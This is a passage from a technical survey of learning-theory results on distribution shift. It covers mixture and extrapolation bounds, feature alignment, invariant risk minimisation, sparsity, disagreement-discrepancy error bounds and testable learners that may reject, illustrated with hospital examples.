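Every bound so far in this section assumes that environments are sampled at random. This is hard to satisfy in practice, because research data usually come from hospitals that volunteered or that already keep good electronic records. If training environments come from one meta-distribution and test environments from another, the average risk can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the two. A distance of 0.2 can add 20 percentage points to the average error, and adding training environments does not reduce this. This is the same result as Theorem 1 of Ben-David and colleagues, with environments in place of inputs.

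Even within the population, rare environments get little protection. If 1% of hospitals use an unusual scanner, a random sample of 100 hospitals has a 37% chance of including none of them. Failing completely on that scanner adds only one percentage point to a model's average risk. The model also satisfies a guarantee that allows failure in 1% of environments, so that guarantee does not protect the patients at those hospitals.

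An alternative is to drop random sampling and describe which test environments the training environments cover. The simplest such description is a mixture. If the test environment T combines the training environments with weights w_j that are non-negative and add up to 1, then

R_T(h) = Σ w_j · R_j(h) ≤ max R_j(h),

because risk is an average over cases. A model with an error of at most 10% in each of three training hospitals has an error of at most 10% in any mixture of them. This holds exactly, for every model and every loss, and it needs no meta-distribution. Min-max ERM is the natural algorithm here too, since it minimises the right-hand side. If T lies outside the mixtures, its distance from the nearest one enters as a constant, much as in the mixture bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Albuquerque and colleagues (2019) build on this idea for unseen environments by restricting them to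 a neighbourhood of such a reference set.

Extrapolation also allows negative weights, as long as the weights still add up to 1 and the result is a valid distribution. Suppose children make up 60% of patients at one hospital and 40% at another, and neither the children nor the adults differ between hospitals. A model errs on 15% of children and 5% of adults, so its error is 11% at the first hospital and 9% at the second. Mixtures of the two cover clinics with between 40% and 60% children. The patient distribution at a clinic with only children is three times the first hospital's minus twice the second's, so the model's error there is 3 · 11% − 2 · 9% = 15%.

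In this case the shift adds no constant that more data could not remove, but it magnifies sampling error. If each hospital's error rate is uncertain by one percentage point, the clinic's is uncertain by up to five. In general, if no weight is below −c, the worst risk that extrapolation can produce is

max R_j(h) + c · Σ (max R_i(h) − R_j(h)),

where the sum runs over the training environments j and each maximum is over all of them. The second term grows with the differences in a model's risk among the training environments and vanishes if the risk is the same in all of them.

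Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) study both kinds of combination as a repeated game. As Li and colleagues describe it, an adversary chooses a new environment from the allowed combinations in each round, and the learner, which has unlimited data from each environment, updates its model. According to Gouk and colleagues, ERM is optimal in the worst case in this game too.

All of this assumes that the test environment is a combination of the training environments, but many changes are not of that kind. In the linear example of the first section, hospitals differed in the slope a that linked an illness to an instrument's reading. The pooled predictor (X1 + X2)/2 has an error of 0.555 at slope 0.9 and 0.455 at slope 1.1. Extrapolating these values in a straight line to a slope of −1 gives 1.5, but the actual error there is 3.5. The error includes the square of the slope, so no weighting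 of the two training hospitals reproduces the test hospital.

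## Can learning invariant features remove the constant?

In the linear example, the predictor X1 works without weighting the training hospitals, because its error is 1 at every slope. A learner that could on its own find features like X1 would not need information about how the test environment differs from the training ones.

Two families of methods try to learn such features. Both split a model into a feature map φ, which turns each input into features, and a classifier that uses only those features. Feature alignment trains φ so that the features have the same distribution in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, trains φ so that the features have the same relation to the label in every environment. These aims can conflict. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, a measured cause of the illness has different distributions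 at the two hospitals, even if any given value implies the same risk at both. IRM can keep this measurement, while alignment has to remove or distort it.

### Making the features look alike

Theorem 2 bounds the test error by the sum of the training error, half the divergence and the joint error λ. Labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs are enough to estimate the first two, so alignment methods minimise those and leave out λ. The best-known method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues, trains one network to predict an input's environment from its features, and trains the feature map to make that prediction fail.

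*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows why leaving out λ is risky. A feature map restricts the learner to classifiers that depend only on the features. Because the divergence is a maximum over pairs of classifiers and the joint error λ is a minimum over classifiers, this restriction can only lower the divergence and can only raise λ.

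In the extreme case, φ sends every input to the same value. The divergence falls to 0 and the features are useless, but the problem can be detected from the high training error. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which it can't be detected that way, using their two intervals from earlier. Training inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5. Test inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. On the original inputs, a classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either environment. The feature map adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the test inputs, so both become uniform between 0 and 1. Label 1 now lies above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in the test environment. At each point, any classifier on these features is wrong in exactly one environment, so its training and test error rates add up to 1.

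The table shows what this does to Theorem 2 if the original class contains all classifiers that output 1 on a single interval.

| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Half the divergence | 1 | 0 |
| Joint error | 0 | 1 |
| Bound for a classifier without training errors | 1 | 1 |
| Worst test error of such a classifier | 0.5 | 1 |

Aligning features across environments leaves the bound unchanged but doubles the worst error. It moves the constant from the divergence to the joint error, and only the divergence can be measured with unlabelled data.

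The joint error is 0 if φ instead sends each test input x to 2 − x. The features are again uniform between 0 and 1, but label 1 now lies above 0.5 in both environments. Both maps align the inputs perfectly and allow zero training error, so the training data and the unlabelled test inputs give no basis for choosing between them.

Johansson and colleagues find the same ambiguity when φ only selects a measurement. Each patient has two measurements between −1 and 1 and is ill if the second is positive. The two measurements always have opposite signs in training and the same sign in the test environment. Either one alone has the same distribution in both environments and predicts the training labels perfectly. But a learner that keeps the first is wrong on every test patient, while one that keeps the second makes no test errors. Covariate shift holds for the pair of measurements but not for the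 first alone, because a negative first measurement means illness in training and health in the test environment.

### When label frequencies differ

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every alignment method. Let d_Y be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label frequencies in the two environments (the square root of the divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1), and d_Z the same distance between the feature distributions. If d_Y is at least d_Z, then

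R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ · (d_Y − d_Z)².

Suppose 50% of patients at the training hospital are ill, compared with 10% at the test clinic. If the features are perfectly aligned, d_Z is 0 and the error rates at the two sites must add up to at least 0.07.

A more direct argument gives a much larger figure. If the features have the same distribution in both places, any classifier that uses them predicts illness equally often in both. In each place, its error rate is at least the difference between how often it predicts illness and how often illness occurs. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between the two illness rates, 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so a classifier with no training errors is wrong on at least 40% of the clinic's patients.

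This can create a constant where there was none. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when some measurement exceeds a limit, and ill patients are alike at both places, as are healthy patients. Then no case is more than 1.8 times as common at the clinic as in training. By the earlier weight-ratio argument, any classifier's test error is at most 1.8 times its error in the training environment, so plain ERM succeeds with enough data. Johansson and colleagues likewise argue that the training data only need to cover the test inputs, and that requiring the two distributions to match is often too strict.

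The lower bound is uninformative when label frequencies agree. Zhao and colleagues note that it is 0 in their own interval example, where the error rates add up to 1.

They also trained DANN on four pairs of digit collections whose label frequencies differ. Test accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy kept rising. That fits the theory, but the experiment does not separate the effect of label frequencies from other effects of long training.

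### Treating the joint error as fixed

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Barycentric-alignment and Reconstruction Loss Minimization for Domain Generalization*, observe that most alignment methods treat the joint error as a constant, although it depends on the feature map that the method is changing. They derive a bound whose last term really is fixed. For an absolute loss between 0 and 1, it reads

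R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D + K · (rec_S + rec_T) + σ.

D is the distance between the feature distributions, and rec_S and rec_T are the average errors of a second function that reconstructs the inputs from their features. K limits how fast the test label can change with the input. The fixed term σ is the smaller cross-error between the two labelling rules.

The reconstruction terms penalise feature maps that merge different inputs, whether or not the merging is harmful. In the interval example, both maps merge pairs of inputs that are 2 apart on average, so rec_S + rec_T is at least 2 for either map. K must be at least 1 for the test label to change from 1 to 0 between the inputs 1 and 2. The bound is therefore vacuous for both maps, although one allows a test error of 0. Nobody can compute rec_T or D without test inputs, so the training algorithm of Lyu and colleagues drops rec_T and replaces D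 with distances among the training environments.

In domain generalisation, alignment methods can only align the training environments with each other. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, adapt a bound by Albuquerque and colleagues to this case. With weights α_i that add up to 1, it becomes

R_T(h) ≤ Σ α_i · (R_i(h) + λ_i) + ½ · min div(Q, T) + ½ · max div(i, j).

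The maximum runs over pairs of training environments, and alignment reduces it. The minimum runs over a reference set of distributions Q whose average divergence from the training environments is no larger than that maximum. If alignment brings the maximum to 0, the last term vanishes and the set contains only distributions that the class cannot distinguish from the training features, but the distance from T to the set may have grown. Sicilia and colleagues acknowledge that λ can also grow, and assume that it stays small because its growth is hard to test.

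### A stable relation to the label

IRM constrains the relation between features and labels. It minimizes total training risk over feature maps φ and classifiers w, subject to w being the best classifier on top of φ in each training environment. For squared loss, this means that a given feature value has the same average label in all of these environments.

Solving this exactly is hard, because each condition contains its own optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train a simpler objective. They treat φ as the whole predictor, multiply its output by a number w, and minimise

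Σ [ R_e(φ) + κ · (slope of R_e(w·φ) at w = 1)² ],

where the sum runs over the training environments e and κ sets the weight of the penalty. If scaling the predictions up or down would lower the risk in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty applies.

Their experiment with coloured digits shows the intended effect. The label indicates whether a digit is 5 or higher, but a quarter of the labels are flipped. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour has an average training error of 15%, compared with 25% for one that reads shape perfectly, so ERM relies on colour. But colour predicts the label slightly better in one training environment than in the other, so the penalty discourages using it. The colour classifier's error rises to 90% in the test environment,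 while the shape classifier's error is 25% in every environment.

Two environments are not always enough. Take the linear example with unlimited data from two hospitals with slopes 0.9 and 1.1, and consider predictors v₁X1 + v₂X2. At a hospital with slope a, the penalty is zero if

v₁ + 2a·v₂ = v₁² + 2a·v₁v₂ + (2a² + 1)·v₂².

X1 satisfies this equation for every a. But for the slopes 0.9 and 1.1 there is another solution, about −0.32·X1 + 0.66·X2. Its output has exactly the same relation to Y at both hospitals, and its average training error is 1, equal to X1's, so the IRM objective has the same value for both predictors. If the hospital with slope 1.1 has more weight, the objective is lower for the second predictor, a false invariant. At slope −1 this predictor's error is 7.1, about twice that of pooled least squares.

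A third hospital with a different slope eliminates the false solution in principle. But if its slope is 1, the two sides of the equation differ by only 0.009, and it would take about 50,000 patients from that hospital for the difference to reach two standard errors. With a very different slope, far fewer patients would be enough.

### How many environments does IRM need?

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models with d inputs and a feature map of rank r, a solution that is invariant across about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments is invariant across all environments. In the linear example, d = 2 and r = 1, so the formula gives three environments, as we found. Randomly splitting one data set does not help, because the parts have the same distribution.

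*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies classification with unlimited data from each environment. The learner sees a linear mixture of Gaussian features. Some of these features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The other d_e, called environmental features, have means and variances that change between environments. If the number of environments E is at most d_e and the environments' mean vectors for these features are linearly independent, the IRM objective has a solution that uses environmental features and has lower training risk than the correct invariant predictor.

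An example with two hospitals and two environmental features shows how this happens. Each hospital records one invariant measurement, which averages 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, and readings from two instruments. The instruments average 1.5 and 0.5 in ill patients at hospital A, and 0.5 and 1.5 at hospital B, with the signs reversed in healthy patients. All variances are 1. Each instrument's average changes between the hospitals, but the sum of the two readings averages 2 in ill patients at both, so IRM's invariance requirement does not rule out the sum.

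| Features used | Error at A and B | Error where both instruments are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant measurement | 16% | 16% |
| Sum of the instruments | 8% | 92% |
| Both | 4% | 72% |

In general, making a combination of d_e features look the same in E environments means solving E equations with d_e unknowns. With fewer environments than features, the equations have many solutions.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also state that E > d_e is sufficient, apart from exceptional cases. This threshold appears to be one too low. A counterexample uses the same invariant measurement and a single environmental feature, with average 1 and variance 1 in one environment and average 1.5 and variance 2 in the other. The measurement plus 0.414 times the environmental feature has the same best classifier in both environments. Its errors are 9.6% and 8.1%, below the invariant predictor's 16%, so IRM selects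 it even though E = 2 exceeds d_e = 1. Small changes to these numbers leave a similar solution, so the case is not exceptional. With d_e + 2 environments, the equations generally have no such solution. The correction matters little when d_e is large, and the required number of environments still grows in proportion to d_e.

Counting equations no longer works when feature maps are nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, it can match the correct invariant predictor on all but about 3 in 10¹⁴ training inputs, so its penalty is close to zero. In a test environment far from the training ones, it gives the same answers as ERM on almost all inputs, and its error can exceed 97% if the environmental features' relationship to the label has reversed strongly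 enough. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training would find it.

### A logarithmic number of environments

A different algorithm can need far fewer environments. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, match the distributions of features separately for each label, so differences in label frequencies do no harm. The algorithm works in rounds:

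1. It takes a small group of training environments that it has not used before.
2. It looks for the largest set of feature directions whose covariances, given the label, are identical across the group.
3. It discards everything else and repeats the process with a new group.

Each round removes a constant fraction of the environmental features, so the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of d_e, up to further logarithmic factors. If every round halved the number of features, ten rounds would reduce 1,000 to about one. A combination that matches by coincidence in one group is unlikely to match in the next, which prevents the false solutions that IRM allows. Chen and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, both IRM and ERM can still fail when E is at most d_e.

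This saving depends on the strong assumption that the covariances of the environmental features contain independent random noise in each environment, which makes accidental matches rare. Hospitals that bought the same instrument would violate it. Chen and colleagues mention that under this assumption another algorithm needs only a constant number of environments, but they call it extremely brittle. The algorithm also must be given the number of invariant features and unlimited data from each environment. In finite samples no two covariance matrices are exactly equal, so a practical version would need a tolerance, and the theorem doesn't specify how many examples that would take.

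### Finite samples

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) analyse IRM with finite data, allowing the average squared penalty to be at most ε instead of exactly 0. Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor and need similar numbers of examples.

The methods differ if some inputs are effects of the label, or if a hidden cause influences both. ERM then stays biased with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, IRM comes within a distance of order √ε of the correct invariant predictor after about

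(16·L⁴/ε²) · ln(2M/δ)

examples, where M is the number of candidate feature maps and L limits the slope in the penalty. For L = 1, M = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is about 68,000 examples. Halving the distance requires a quarter of the ε and therefore 16 times as many examples.

More data reduces the error here only if there are enough environments. For polynomial models of degree p with n inputs, the required number is of order n^p, so a model of degree 2 with 100 inputs needs on the order of 10,000 environments.

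### Limiting how much a feature can change

The results so far use specific models of how the data arise. Ye, Xie and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, replace these with a general assumption about features. The **variation** of a feature is the largest distance between its distributions in any two environments, given the same label. Its **informativeness** measures how well it separates the labels, using the worst environment for each pair of labels. An **expansion function** s then limits how much variation can grow. For every sufficiently informative feature,

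variation across all environments ≤ s(variation across the training environments).

The function must increase, and s(x) must approach 0 as x does. An informative feature that doesn't vary in training therefore cannot vary anywhere.

If such a function exists and the classifier on top of the features is linear, the worst risk over all environments exceeds the worst training-environment risk by at most a constant times s(V). V is the largest training variation of any combination of the model's features. Ye and colleagues also construct problems in which the gap is at least another constant times s(V), so a better proof could not remove the dependence on s.

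For nonlinear classifiers, the bound is much weaker. With d features, it is proportional to s(V) raised to the power α²/(α + d)². A larger α means the feature distributions are smoother and have lighter tails. If α equals d, the exponent is 1/4, so reducing s(V) from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the bound by a factor of only about three.

The term s(V) replaces the divergence and the joint error. More examples make the estimate of V more accurate but do not make V smaller. The learner can choose features with a lower V, though this may raise the training error.

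The two-hospital example shows how strong the assumption is. The sum of the instruments has zero variation across A and B and is more informative than the invariant measurement. But the sum changes completely at a hospital with reversed instruments, so no expansion function exists if such hospitals are possible. Requiring enough informativeness to exclude the sum would also exclude the invariant measurement. Ye and colleagues give a simpler unlearnable case. Every training image with label 0 has a red background and every training image with label 1 has a blue one, but the colours are swapped in the test environment. Nothing in the training environments then shows that the task concerns the digits rather than the colours.

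### Relying on few features

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) begins with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. In the test photographs, that pixel is yellow. As in the example with two scanners, the divergence is at its maximum if the hypothesis class contains the functions "always 0" and "1 if the pixel is yellow". Theorem 2 is then vacuous, although hardly anyone would expect the network to fail.

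Their theorem restricts the class to classifiers that depend on at most k of n features, and assumes that one of these, f, is always right. After a number of examples of order

(d + k·ln n)/ε,

up to logarithmic factors, every such classifier h without training errors has a test error of at most ε. Here d is the VC dimension for a fixed choice of k features. The guarantee covers every test environment in which the features used by h or f have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change arbitrarily, so the pixel does no harm unless h uses it. Searching among many features is cheap. For k = 10, going from a thousand features to a million raises k·ln n from 69 to 138.

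The condition has to include the features of h. Otherwise h could be a rule like the fourth model in the scanner example, which follows one feature as long as a second keeps its training value, but predicts the opposite when the second changes. Sparsity excludes this rule if k = 1 but not if k = 2. Even with k = 1, sparsity doesn't help when two features coincide in training. If every cow stands on grass and no camel does, a rule based on cow shape and a rule based on grass each depend on only one feature. On a beach, the joint distribution of shape and grass is different, so the guarantee no longer applies.

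Individual pixels are rarely meaningful features in a photograph, so Aaronson and colleagues prove a second version for classifiers that depend on a few linear combinations of the inputs. The number of examples this version needs can grow in proportion to n rather than log n. If no classifier in the class is always right, the bound on the test error again includes the joint error λ and becomes (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training-environment error in the class and r is the weight ratio on the relevant features. With opt = 5%, λ = 10% and r = 0.5, the bound stays above 30% however much data the learner has.

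### Which assumptions can training data check?

Each method replaces the residual with an assumption about the test environment. Training data can sometimes refute the assumption, but they cannot confirm it.

| Method | Assumption that replaces the residual | Can training data check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with test inputs (DANN) | The joint error stays small after the feature map | No, this needs test labels |
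| Alignment of training environments (Sicilia and colleagues) | The joint error stays small and the test features resemble the training features | No |
| Alignment with reconstruction (Lyu and colleagues) | Test inputs are also easy to align and reconstruct, and the labelling rules agree | Only among the training environments |
| IRM | A relation that is stable in training is stable in the test environment | A further training environment can refute it |
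| Iterative matching (Chen and colleagues) | Environmental features vary randomly, and invariant ones do not vary | Partly, by testing for matches in new training environments |
| Expansion function (Ye and colleagues) | Variation grows by no more than s allows | A held-out training environment can refute a proposed s |
| Sparsity (Aaronson and colleagues) | The features of h and f are distributed as in training | No; unlabelled test inputs can check those of h, but f is unknown |

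Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, reach a similar conclusion by separating necessary from sufficient conditions. Data from a few training environments are not enough to verify the sufficient conditions, such as a truly invariant feature map. One necessary condition is that the feature map keeps all the information about the features that determine the label. Alignment can violate this condition by discarding whatever differs between environments. They define success as finding one model that is optimal in every environment. No such model exists in the linear example, because the best predictor depends on the slope.

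### What the right features leave behind

A learner that has solved all these problems and found X1 has an error a²/(1 + a²) higher than that of the best predictor for a known slope a. The table compares this excess risk with that of the pooled predictor and the false invariant from the two hospitals.

| Test slope a | X1 | Pooled predictor | False invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
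| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.6 |

Compared with pooled least squares, predicting from X1 alone reduces the excess risk at slope −1 from 3 to 0.5 but raises it at slope 1 from 0 to 0.5. Its excess risk always stays below 1, while that of the pooled predictor has no upper limit. This bound is valuable if extreme slopes are possible. But more patients or more training hospitals would not remove the remaining excess risk, because X2 contains information about Y that X1 lacks, and using it correctly requires knowing the slope.

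Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, recover some of this kind of information from unlabelled test inputs. The relation between inputs and label may change, provided that it splits into a fixed part, which the learner estimates in training, and a changing part, which it can estimate without labels. Suppose that among patients of a certain age, a blood marker averages 8 in the ill and 2 in the healthy at every hospital, but the share of ill patients varies. If patients of that age at a new hospital average 5, half of them are ill, because 8 · 0.5 + 2 · 0.5 = 5. This calculation gives the wrong share if the new hospital's laboratory measures the marker differently, and the learner can detect the error from the average only if it falls below 2 or above 8.

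## What can data from the test environment add?

In the blood-marker example, the average reading at a new hospital shows how many of its patients are ill only if the marker behaves there as it did in training. Every use of unlabelled test data needs some assumption of this kind about the labels. Labelled test data can replace the assumption, but a doctor first has to diagnose some of the new hospital's patients.

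### Estimating the divergence from unlabelled inputs

Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a divergence with an ordinary classifier. Take equally many inputs from the training and test environments, label each one with its origin, and train a classifier to predict the origin. Let e_S be the share of training inputs that it mistakes for test inputs, and e_T the share of test inputs that it mistakes for training inputs. The set of inputs that it assigns to the test environment then contains a share e_S of the training inputs and a share 1 − e_T of the test inputs. These shares differ by 1 − e_S − e_T, so half the divergence between the two samples is

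1 − min (e_S + e_T),

where the minimum runs over all classifiers in the class. (Their Lemma 2 also requires the class to contain the reverse of each classifier.) If the best classifier is wrong about 30% of the inputs from each environment, half the divergence is 0.4. If it does no better than guessing, the divergence is 0.

This procedure usually gives too low a value for Theorem 2, partly because it compares the sets that single classifiers pick out, while the HΔH-divergence compares the sets on which two classifiers disagree. Suppose the class consists of cut-offs in either direction. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, half of the test inputs lie between −2 and −1, and the other half between 1 and 2. A single cut-off can separate at most half of the test inputs from the training inputs, so the estimate is 0.5. But two cut-offs in the same direction, one at −1 and the other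 at 1, disagree on every training input and on no test input, so half the HΔH-divergence is 1.

The other reason is the computational difficulty mentioned earlier. In practice, people minimise a smoother loss than the error rate and may miss the best classifier, so failing to tell two hospitals apart does not show that they are alike.

The estimate can still help rank training environments. Ben-David and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether an Amazon product review was positive. The training environment was books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware, and the test environment was clothing. The more easily another linear classifier could tell the two product types apart, the higher the test error was. But the estimate was useless as a bound for books and DVDs, because the distance alone was well above the 50% error of random guessing.

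They left the joint error λ out of this calculation because one set of positive and negative words works for most products. In general, estimating λ takes about as many test labels as picking the best classifier in the class from test data alone. They point out that a learner with that many test labels would not need the training environment.

### Searching for labels that would make the model fail

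Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace λ with an assumption about one trained model. For a model h and any other model h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy

Δ(h, h′) = R_T(h, h′) − R_S(h, h′),

which is how much more often the two disagree on test inputs than on training inputs. If h′ is the true labelling rule y*, disagreement is the same as error, so

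R_T(h) = R_S(h) + Δ(h, y*)

holds exactly. Nobody knows y* on the test inputs, so Rosenfeld and Garg search a class of simple models for a "critic" h′ that makes Δ(h, h′) as large as possible. They assume that the true labels are no worse for h than this critic, or Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′). It follows that R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + Δ(h, h′).

In the earlier example with two scanners, Theorem 2 gave the correct measurement rule a bound of 1 because "always healthy" and "ill if the image comes from scanner B" disagree completely on scanner B. Each of these two models disagrees with the measurement rule on half of the patients in each environment, so the largest discrepancy and the new bound are both 0, which is the true error. If we add the model that follows the measurement on scanner A and reverses it on scanner B, the discrepancy and the bound both rise to 1, as they should.

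The assumption can fail when the critics are too simple to express the true labels, as with the alternating points. There, the model "always 0" is wrong on every test input, but its discrepancy with any cut-off is at most 1/N. With N = 1,000, the formula would bound the error at 0.1% when it is really 100%.

For a neural network, the method works as follows:

1. Train the network on the training environment and freeze it.
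2. Represent each input by the network's internal features, or by its logits (the raw scores that it gives to each class).
3. Train a linear critic on this representation to agree with the network on training inputs and to disagree with it on test inputs.
4. Repeat this with several starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
5. Add that discrepancy to the network's error on held-out training-environment data.

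Step 3 needs a suitable loss for disagreement. Rosenfeld and Garg found that the losses in earlier work could become very small while the critic still agreed with the network. They instead used a convex loss that compares the critic's score for the network's answer with its average score for the other classes, and found larger discrepancies.

With n_S held-out training-environment examples and n_T test inputs, sampling error adds

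√( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T) )

to the bound. At δ = 0.01 this is 0.034 for 10,000 of each. Some of the test sets in their experiments had only 68 images, for which the term is at least 0.18.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image collections, including satellite and medical images, with several ways of training the network. The table shows how often the true error stayed below the predicted error, and the average distance between the two. It also includes average thresholded confidence (ATC), an earlier method that estimates accuracy from how often the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. It lists results for networks trained with domain-adversarial methods such as DANN separately.

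| Method | Held, other training | Average gap | Held, domain-adversarial | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy on features | 100% | 0.28 | 100% | 0.19 |
| Discrepancy on logits | 99% | 0.15 | 75% | 0.09 |
| Discrepancy on logits, no sampling term | 76% | 0.08 | 42% | 0.06 |
| ATC | 30% | 0.07 | 18% | 0.08 |

ATC's error estimates are closer to the true error on average, but they are usually too low. The discrepancy bound computed on logits held in almost every case outside the domain-adversarial group, but it overstated the error by about 15 percentage points. Its failures with DANN occur because a critic with discrepancy Δ also yields a classifier that distinguishes training inputs from test inputs with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. DANN trains features on which no such classifier works, so the method can't find a critic with high discrepancy on those features.

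The record is good evidence for image shifts like the ones tested. It does not make the assumption any weaker, because the assumption and the bound are equivalent apart from sampling error, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge. They defend the assumption by arguing that simple functions of a network's features can usually label shifted images well, so the true labels should rarely be worse than every simple critic.

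### Learners that may refuse

Another way to use unlabelled inputs is to let the learner decline. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs and then either rejects or returns a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness:** if it returns a classifier, the test error of that classifier is at most ε.
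- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it does not reject.

The guarantee holds for any test environment, provided that one classifier in the class is correct in both the training and test environments. If no such classifier exists, the guarantee weakens to a multiple of λ, plus ε.

One of their methods uses the disagreement region, the set of inputs on which the classifiers that fit the training data give different answers. In an earlier example, training inputs were uniform between 0 and 2, test inputs were uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct cut-off was 0.5. The disagreement region there is the interval between the two training inputs on either side of the cut-off, which is about 0.004 wide on average with a thousand training examples. Every test input outside it has a known label. The learner counts the test inputs that fall inside,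 about 0.4% of them, and can certify an error of at most that percentage plus a small allowance for sampling. Theorem 2 could never certify an error below 50% here. In the example with a gap in the training data from −1 to 1, all test inputs fall inside the disagreement region, so the learner rejects.

For linear classifiers whose boundary need not pass through the origin, the method based on the disagreement region can require exponentially many samples as the number of measurements grows. So Klivans and colleagues also compare moments, which are averages of products of a few measurements. The learner rejects if any moment differs too much between the training and test inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. This works if two low-degree polynomials bound the true labelling rule from above and below and are close together on the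 training inputs. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the test inputs.

These algorithms are efficient for several classes, including linear classifiers and decision trees, when the training inputs follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian. For some other classes, certifying a classifier is much harder than learning one. Learning a convex region in d dimensions from Gaussian data takes time of roughly 2^√d, but any learner that also certifies its classifier needs time exponential in d.

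Klivans and colleagues prove that a term proportional to the joint error λ is unavoidable, even when the learner is allowed to refuse. Suppose two hospitals have the same distribution of inputs, and 10% of patients at each belong to some group. All patients at the first hospital are healthy. At the second, patients outside the group are healthy, and those in the group are either all healthy or all ill. The learner has to accept because the inputs match, and its data are the same in both cases. If it calls everyone healthy, it is wrong on 10% of patients at the second hospital when the group is ill, and any other answer for the group is wrong when the group is healthy. The joint error is 0.1 if the group is ill and 0 if it is healthy.

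Completeness is also a weak requirement. A learner can satisfy it while rejecting after every slight change in the inputs, even a harmless one. PQ learning is a finer alternative that allows the learner to refuse individual patients. The learner returns a classifier and a selector. The selector may turn away at most a share ε of inputs from the training environment, and at most a share ε of all test inputs may be both accepted by the selector and misclassified. Because the second limit is a share of all test inputs, the error rate among patients who get a diagnosis can be much higher than ε. With ε = 2% and a selector that accepts only 5% of test inputs, it could be 40%.

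Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting whole test sets and rejecting single inputs are equally hard if the training inputs may have any distribution. The new direction turns a learner that rejects whole test sets into one that rejects single inputs. When the first learner rejects, the difference it detected between the training and test samples yields a rule that guesses slightly better than chance which sample an input came from. Applying such rules repeatedly divides the inputs into regions. In some regions, the learner accepts and supplies a classifier. Others contain almost only test inputs, which the selector rejects. The remaining regions contain so few test inputs that any label will do.

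Because of this equivalence, known hardness results also apply here. Without assumptions on the training inputs, an efficient testable learner for linear classifiers would also solve a problem about logical formulas that theorists treat as a standard example of an intractable problem. This difficulty disappears if the learner can obtain labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the test set.

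Other successors extend the method or change what the learner certifies. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) trains a classifier first and then applies a localised discrepancy test to the test inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for broad classes of regression problems, and for bounded training inputs they run as fast as the best known algorithms without shift. Stavropoulos lets the learner return h only if, for every f in the class, h and f disagree on test inputs at most as often as f errs in training, plus ε. Checking this requires no test labels. Taking f to be the best joint classifier then bounds the test error of h by λ + ε.

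### Mixing in labelled test data

Now let the learner have m labelled examples, with a share β from the test environment and the rest from training. It minimises α times the error on the test examples plus 1 − α times the error on the training examples. For a given classifier, this weighted risk differs from the test risk by 1 − α times the difference between the two environments' risks, which is at most (1 − α)·(½·div(S, T) + λ). The argument for several training environments then gives Theorem 3 of Ben-David and colleagues. Apart from the error in estimating the divergence, it reads

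R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_T(h_T) + 4·√( α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β) ) · √( (2d·ln(2(m + 1)) + 2·ln(8/δ)) / m ) + 2(1 − α)·(½·div(S, T) + λ).

With α = 1 the residual is gone, but the learner uses only its test examples. A smaller α reduces the sampling error because the learner also uses the many training examples, but it brings back part of the residual.

To find the best α, Ben-David and colleagues drop constants and logarithms. With m_T test examples, m_S training examples and A = ½·div(S, T) + λ, the quantity to minimise is

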